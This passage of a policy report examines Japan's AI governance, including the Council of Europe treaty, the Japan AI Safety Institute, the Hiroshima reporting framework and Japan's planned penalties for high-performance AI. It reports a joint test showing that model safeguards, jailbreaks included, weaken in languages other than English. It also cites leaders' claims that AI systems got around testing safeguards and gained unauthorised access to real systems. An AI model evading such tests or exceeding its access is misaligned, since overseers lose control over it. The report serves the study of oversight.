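Both scholars had thought about the treaty before Japan signed it. *AI ガバナンスの国際協調* (International Cooperation on AI Governance), which they wrote with four colleagues (Ema, Ichikawa, Jitsuzumi et al., 2023), discussed how Japan should respond to the draft. Its recommendations placed the treaty alongside the Hiroshima AI Process and a G7 ministerial declaration that had called for flexible governance based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and so treated a human rights treaty and a flexible domestic policy as parts of the same discussion.

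Japan's policy has not been entirely consistent, as Habuka's own earlier report shows. In the first half of 2024 the government was planning to regulate large models, the issue that most concerns safety advocates, but it had dropped the plan by February 2025. Its policy has been steady since then, and its preference for sector-by-sector law goes back further.

The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* also warns against calling the policy "hands-off", because Japan combines non-binding guidelines with binding law. This defence is fair as long as the binding laws are strong enough to cover the harms AI causes.

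### The case that the language exceeds the law

The opposite view is that Japan endorsed ambitious language on rights and safety abroad without giving itself the means to enforce it at home. Critics of the treaty have made part of this argument, though not about Japan. The Forum on Information and Democracy, which works on democratic rules for digital information, regretted that the treaty does not automatically apply to the private sector. It also objected to the vagueness of "appropriate measures", an option negotiators added in the final rounds.

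Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, who reported on the draft for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, wanted member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified. She hoped reporting requirements and pressure from other governments would bring improvements over time. Japan is not a member state, but it would face much the same pressure if it ratified.

In Japan, the criticism is strongest where existing law is unclear or becoming weaker. By May 2025 the government had revised about 98 percent of some 8,000 rules that required people to do tasks such as inspecting equipment in person. Many of these tasks can now be given to AI. But as Habuka points out, the reforms did not settle which AI systems are good enough to replace a human inspector, or who is liable if a system fails.

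Data protection is another example. In 2025 Japan's privacy regulator was considering whether to let companies share personal data, and acquire sensitive data, without consent if they used it only for statistics, a category that includes AI development. Habuka welcomed the idea but thought the regulator still had to work out who would check that companies kept to the permitted use. If a government relies on existing laws instead of AI rules, relaxing those laws leaves it with fewer safeguards.

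The critics' argument also has limits. Penalties make the EU's rules stricter, but that is not evidence that the rules prevent more harm. Japanese companies may also follow official advice because they want to protect their reputation or their relations with ministries. Japan has not ratified the treaty, so it cannot yet have broken it.

Japan's signature does not legally contradict the Act, and the negotiators wrote the treaty so that countries with light AI laws could join. Japan can therefore sign without changing its approach to companies, but this does not address the critics' concern about whether that approach protects people.

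Japan's declaration on the private sector would be the most useful evidence. If it listed specific laws, regulators and remedies, the rights language would have legal backing, but a general reference to voluntary guidelines would support the critics. The cabinet needs the Diet's approval to conclude a treaty, so ministers would probably have to defend their choice in public. Choosing an advisory board without powers of its own as the oversight body would be hard to reconcile with the treaty.

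Other evidence could come sooner from the Act itself, especially from cases in which the government found that an AI system had harmed people and the company refused to change it. If officials could use another law to stop the harm, Japan's approach would have worked without fines in the Act. If they could only repeat their advice, the government would have to decide whether to take the stronger measures Ishiba had described to the Diet.

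## Japan's safety commitments and its later conduct

In early 2025 Japan's safety policy depended on the cooperation of companies and other governments. Japan relied on an institute that studied how to test AI systems, a public questionnaire for AI developers, and a group of countries that supported the Hiroshima AI Process. None of these gave officials power over a developer that refused to take part. By November 2026, under Prime Minister Takaichi, the government was drafting legal duties for providers of the most capable systems.

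### What Japan AISI can and cannot do

The government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) in February 2024 to study and evaluate AI safety. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. It has written guides to safety evaluation and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. According to Kiuchi's July 2025 slides on the AI Promotion Act, published by the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ 2025), the institute is to research AI security and build tools for it.

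Japan AISI is not a regulator and cannot make a company hand over a model for testing, fix a fault or delay a release. The AI Promotion Act doesn't fill this gap, because it only lets the state investigate, guide and advise, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 pointed out in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). If Japan AISI found that a chatbot would help users plan a cyberattack, it could tell the developer, but the developer would decide what to do.

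### The International Network's meeting in Paris

Japan is a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links Japan AISI with similar bodies abroad. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and held its second meeting in Paris at the time of the summit.

The network's joint test that February checked whether AI models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in another language. Singapore's institute led the test, and Japan took part along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

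The institutes tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in ten languages, including Japanese, Malay, Farsi and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another AI model and human reviewers assessed the answers.

The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and the AI grader was not always a reliable substitute for human review. An institute that relied on automated grading alone could therefore misjudge a model. The results give Japan a practical reason to have its own institute, since foreign testers are less likely to notice failures in Japanese. The institutes did not need permission to test open-weight models, but thorough tests of a closed model depend on access from the company that owns it,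 which Japan AISI can only request.

### How the reporting framework works

The reporting framework asks organisations to describe their own safety work in public. G7 ministers agreed to create it in March 2024, officials tried out a draft questionnaire with AI organisations, and the G7 settled the final version that December. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, it works as follows:

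1. An organisation checks that it can take part. It must be based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a country that has committed itself to the OECD's AI principles.
2. It answers every question on the OECD's website. Some questions offer fixed choices such as yes or no, and others ask for free text.
3. The OECD adds the organisation to a public list and publishes all its answers.
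4. The organisation answers again each year.

The questions follow the Hiroshima code of conduct and fall into seven groups:

| Group | Example of what an organisation has to explain |
|---|---|
| Identifying and assessing risks | How it defines or classifies the risks of AI |
| Managing risks and information security | How it deals with vulnerabilities over a system's lifetime |
| Transparency about advanced systems | How it shares information about risks with people who have a stake in them |
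| Governance and incidents | Whether it tells users or the public about its risk policies |
| Authenticating content | Whether it uses labels or watermarks to help users recognise AI-generated content |
| Safety research and investment | How it supports research on tracing where content came from |
| Human and global interests | Whether it supports training in digital skills |

The OECD published the first answers, from 19 organisations, on 22 April 2025. Seven of the organisations were Japanese. By November, 24 organisations had answered, including nine Japanese and seven American ones. The respondents included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea.

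Participation was still narrow. The 24 organisations came from only eight countries, while the Hiroshima Friends Group had 59 members at the time. Meta and xAI, two large American developers, were not on the list. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek appear to be ineligible because China does not belong to any of the groups in the first step.

The framework's managers were already looking for ways to make it easier to use. At a meeting in Paris in November 2025, the OECD's staff proposed more fixed-choice answers and separate versions for organisations that develop AI and those that only use it. Japan's representative, Teramura, asked them to consider the needs of small companies and present the answers in a form readers could follow.

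### The Friends Group meeting in Tokyo

Ishiba's government used the Friends Group meeting of 27 and 28 February 2025 to recruit more participants. One stated aim was to make the code of conduct more effective by getting AI developers in the member countries to fill in the questionnaire. Another was to help officials from developing countries understand AI policy and the Hiroshima process.

Ishiba spoke about the benefits and risks of AI in his video message for the opening. The delegates discussed these too, along with governance and international cooperation, and heard presentations from the OECD, the World Bank and Japan's development agency.

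The main concrete result was a "Partners' Community" of companies and other organisations that support the Friends Group. It began with 16 members and had 30 by November 2025, including Amazon, OpenAI and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. Joining is free and carries no obligations. The ministry planned a second Friends Group meeting for March 2026, with ministers or senior officials from all 59 members, and hoped to agree an action plan there.

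### Whether voluntary measures are enough

The Japanese government argues that safety and innovation support each other. In Geneva in July 2026, Onishi told the UN's Global Dialogue that countries needed "trustworthy AI" to promote innovation while dealing with security risks. He said frontier AI, the most advanced models, was making those risks more complex and serious (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

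Voluntary measures also let a government with no AI law and few experts join the Friends Group and learn from the others. Such a government might well refuse to join if it first had to pass legislation. Companies have published information that no international rule required them to give. Annual answers to the same questions should also let readers compare companies and see whether their practices change.

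Critics of voluntary commitments want someone other than the developer to check that developers keep them. After the Paris summit, Amodei called for governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans. In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Finland, Norway, Canada, Germany and Singapore, went further and called for mandatory tests before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They pointed out that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

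Japan was not an original signatory of that call. This is weak evidence of its views, since France, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States were not original signatories either, and other leaders could still sign.

The critics are right about the limits of the reporting framework. Organisations promise to answer accurately, but the framework includes no audit of their answers. A company can explain how it manages risk without publishing test results or giving outsiders access to its model. A company with poor safety practices has the least reason to describe them in public. The government's argument is stronger for countries and companies that want to improve but don't know how.

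### Cooperation with France and the summit bid

Takaichi's government kept to the position that Ishiba's had taken in Paris. In April 2026 Takaichi and Macron issued a joint statement on AI (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Déclaration conjointe franco-japonaise sur la coopération dans le domaine de l’intelligence artificielle*). They reaffirmed their commitment to inclusive, sustainable and accessible AI, in line with the 2025 Paris Statement. They also called for more work to limit AI's environmental impact, a subject that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had left out of its summary of the Paris Statement.

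The two leaders went further on safety than the Paris Statement did. In their joint statement, they asked their countries' AI safety institutes to do more joint research on safety, security and evaluation, and named cybersecurity and information manipulation as risks from powerful models. They also discussed military uses of AI, which the Paris Statement did not cover. They set up a regular dialogue between senior officials but created no duties for companies.

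Macron supported Takaichi's wish to host an AI summit in Japan as soon as possible. In July, Onishi announced in Geneva that Japan would host one "at the earliest opportunity". Three days after the Geneva meeting ended, Takaichi told Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, to arrange it quickly with the other countries concerned. Toshimitsu Motegi, the foreign minister, promised to use every diplomatic opportunity to secure the summit. In November, Takaichi still described hosting as an aim. The bid gives Japan's leader a much more visible role in the summit series than Ishiba had, but it does not show that safety policy has become stricter, because each host chooses its own agenda.

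### The 2026 revision of the basic plan

The cabinet adopted its first basic plan under the AI Promotion Act in December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) linked the quick revision to advances such as the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The new plan warned of a growing threat of cyberattacks and called for closer work with foreign government agencies and AI developers.

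The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) still put promoting AI first. Its subtitle is "Japan AI Transformation; A Stronger Nation. Greater Prosperity", and its sections on using and developing AI come before the one on governance. When the AI Strategic Headquarters approved the draft on 10 July, most of the ministers talked about using AI, in fields from farming to shipbuilding, according to the minutes. The ministers for internal affairs and education repeated the aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported that the plan also seeks to avoid dependence on particular suppliers or countries.

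The larger change was in the governance section. In an overview of the draft plan, the government promised to keep the AI Promotion Act under constant review and to strengthen Japan AISI. The overview also included Project YATA-Shield, a programme to protect government systems and essential services from AI-assisted attacks. Hisashi Matsumoto, who had represented Japan at the Paris summit and was now digital minister, said officials would use several AI models to look for weaknesses in important government systems.

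At the same meeting, Takaichi said the government would re-examine the Act and related rules so that it could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the prime minister's office. This suggests that the government did not think its existing powers and expertise were enough. Officials had been working on the problem for some months, and an April Cabinet Office paper lists three working-group sessions on Japan AISI's functions in February and March.

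### Japan and the 2026 Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted another meeting on AI, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Takaichi took part online. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reported that she named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges from the most advanced AI. She argued that countries had to work together because the effects cross borders, and that they should discuss how to encourage innovation while dealing with risks. The 2025 Paris Statement had not mentioned cyberattacks or loss of control.

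Two days later, Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported for a German news site on Japan that Takaichi had not signed the declaration. Official lists of the signatories point the other way:

| Official list | Governments that signed |
|---|---|
| Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway |
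| Netherlands, 10 November | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes a note that the declaration was open to new endorsements and the text was being updated. The later list of endorsements is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian copy is probably an earlier version, because it lacks a reference to "verification" that appears in both the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Ziegler may have relied on the first list, as other journalists did.

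Japan therefore very probably signed. The Dutch list is imperfect evidence because it omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo developer that the Canadian list includes. But the Netherlands also signed, and it is unlikely to have added Japan by mistake. No Japanese official is known to have given a reason for refusing, which is consistent with Japan having signed.

On this evidence, Japan endorsed both Paris texts. The United Kingdom declined the 2025 statement but signed the 2026 one. The United States signed neither, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended the November meeting. China endorsed the 2025 statement but did not sign the 2026 one.

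The 2026 Paris Call covers safety in much more detail than the 2025 statement. Governments, researchers and companies agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish results that are not sensitive, and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The Call cites the Hiroshima process and the International Network, by then renamed, as work to build on.

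The call is still a set of promises. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacks teeth, and also notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Two companies could therefore find the same dangerous ability in their models, make opposite decisions about release, and both say they had followed the declaration. The signatories did promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the call's effect depends largely on what those authorities require.

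### Plans for penalties in Japan

Two days after the Paris meeting, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would give Japan such requirements. Companies whose AI exceeded a certain performance level would be legally required to take safety measures, 日本時事新聞 reported. The state could demand reports, make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties. The 2026 Paris Call is unlikely to have prompted the draft, because the interval was so short and Takaichi had already announced the review in July.

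The working group presented a fuller outline on 18 November. The rules would cover Japanese and foreign providers of high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. A company would face penalties only if it failed to report or disobeyed an order (日本時事新聞, 19 November). By 27 November, Nippon.com had published *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

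The outline departs clearly from the position of February 2025, when the government's study group had just recommended a law without sanctions. It brings back part of the plan for large foundation models that the government had dropped. It also partly continues Ishiba's policy, which had left room for stronger measures. Its focus on misuse for attacks is closer to the study group's test of actual risk than a simple threshold for computing power would be.

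Most companies that develop or use AI in Japan would remain under the voluntary approach. For the rest, the new duties would depend on whether the state could judge how dangerous a model is and whether a company's precautions work. Japan AISI would be the obvious adviser, but it would need more staff and reliable access to the models. Many of those models belong to foreign companies, so Japan would also need a way to enforce an order against a developer with few employees or assets in the country.
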